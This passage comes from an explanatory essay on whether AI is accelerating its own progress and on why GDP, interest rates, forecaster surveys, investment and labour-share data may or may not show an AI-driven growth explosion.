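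The sevenfold figure is uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the lines. The ratio is also large partly because progress in the earlier period was slow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. That would produce the same bend in the curve without any feedback from AI to research.

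Loss also doesn't measure a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Techkoll reports that two such indices show no acceleration in 2026 to match the fall in loss.

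Progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has also sped up, by a different measure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain but lacks decisive evidence. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later for the same reason. Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. If nostalgebraist is right, each company's progress should speed up once, whereas more accelerations should follow if AI systems are driving their own improvement. Another year or two of data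 could help decide between these explanations.

### Fast progress and slow growth together

Several models allow AI to improve quickly while GDP barely responds. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, even unlimited free software adds only 2 percent to output, because other tasks limit production. In Hanson's model, investors build no machine workers until the human wage reaches the cost of a machine, so growth gives little warning beforehand. In Solomonoff's model, most of the acceleration comes in the last few months before the singularity.

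Current data count against the fastest versions of these models. AI investment in 2025 was far higher in GATE's default run than in reality, and Hanson suggested a date in the mid-2020s for much faster growth, which has not happened. Slower versions of the same models remain possible.

Aggregate output may also be slow to respond to AI because few firms use it seriously. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Comparing firms could distinguish this explanation from weak links. If low adoption is the problem, the heaviest users should already produce far more, whereas weak links should keep even those firms' overall gains well below their gains on the tasks that AI performs.

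The little evidence from AI companies fits weak-link models. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic, where each contributor merges eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa infers that researchers there are plausibly more than twice as productive, though the gain could be much smaller than eightfold. METR also found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automated test. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of human checking to remain a bottleneck.

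### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Investors have a financial reason to think about future growth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + θ × g,

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

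Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. They added that people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise long-term interest rates. Because rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon.

Low rates are better evidence against confidence than against a modest probability. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for ten years, and investors think there is some chance that it then grows by 30 percent a year for twenty years instead of continuing at 2 percent. The formula's values for ρ and θ give these rates on a thirty-year bond:

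| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A one-in-ten chance of explosive growth raises a thirty-year bond's yield above inflation by less than half a percentage point, because the bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which its owner still needs the money. A one-in-ten chance of extinction has almost the same effect. American thirty-year bonds paid about 2.5 percent above inflation in 2025, so investors as a group didn't consider explosive growth likely, but they might have given it a one-in-ten chance.

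Bond markets might also be wrong. Someone who foresees explosive growth can bet on higher rates, but most of the reward may arrive when that person is already rich or has died. Few investors have enough money and patience to move the bond market alone. The theory also uses average consumption, but if most households expected machines to take their jobs while a few owners got rich, they might save more, which would push rates down. A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, because in Furman's simulation ordinary demand for data centres raises rates without any change in expected long-run growth.

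### The record of forecasters

Surveys measure opinions directly, but the answers can depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. A modeller who needs a date for full automation could use either, although they are 69 years apart.

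Even careful forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The experts came closer, but both groups expected too little progress. For example, both gave a low probability to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July of that year.

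This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to raise GDP forecasts, because an economy with weak links can grow slowly even while AI's mathematics scores rise quickly.

### Measurements on which the models disagree

The models predict different paths for the labour share, but the difference may take a long time to show. Suppose labour starts with 60 percent of income and the supply of capital per worker, adjusted for quality, grows by 3 percent a year. After ten years the labour share is 58.6 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, and 61.8 percent if it is 0.8. Changes in house prices or in firms' market power could easily hide a gap that small. If capital per worker grows by 12 percent a year instead, the shares after ten years are 54 and 67 percent. The test is therefore useful only once capital per worker is growing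 fast. A fall in the labour share would then count against models in which human labour remains a bottleneck.

Investment should show a difference earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that America's AI buildout will take an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway boom took. GATE's planner invests 24 percent of world output. In Binder's model, an economy has to shift towards making machinery and buildings of all kinds before it can double every year or so. Furman finds no such shift so far. Investment outside computing has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP, and spending on building factories is down 22 percent in a year. These figures are evidence only against an industrial explosion being under way, because an explosion that began with better software would not need this shift at first.

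For a software explosion, the most informative measurement is research output per unit of computing. In Jones's equation, when efficiency and research effort both grow at steady continuous rates, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β. Once machines do all the research, growth explodes if this ratio is above 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that line. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times, which together come to about 1.9-fold a year. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast research effort has grown, but Epoch AI's two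 figures for computing give a plausible range:

| Efficiency grows each year | λ/β if effort grows 2.5-fold a year | λ/β if effort grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.9-fold | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Some of the measured progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not count on such gains. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small if companies measure progress every few months, because the size of their training runs changes little between measurements. He asks companies to publish these measurements, which would help replace the guesses in the table with data.
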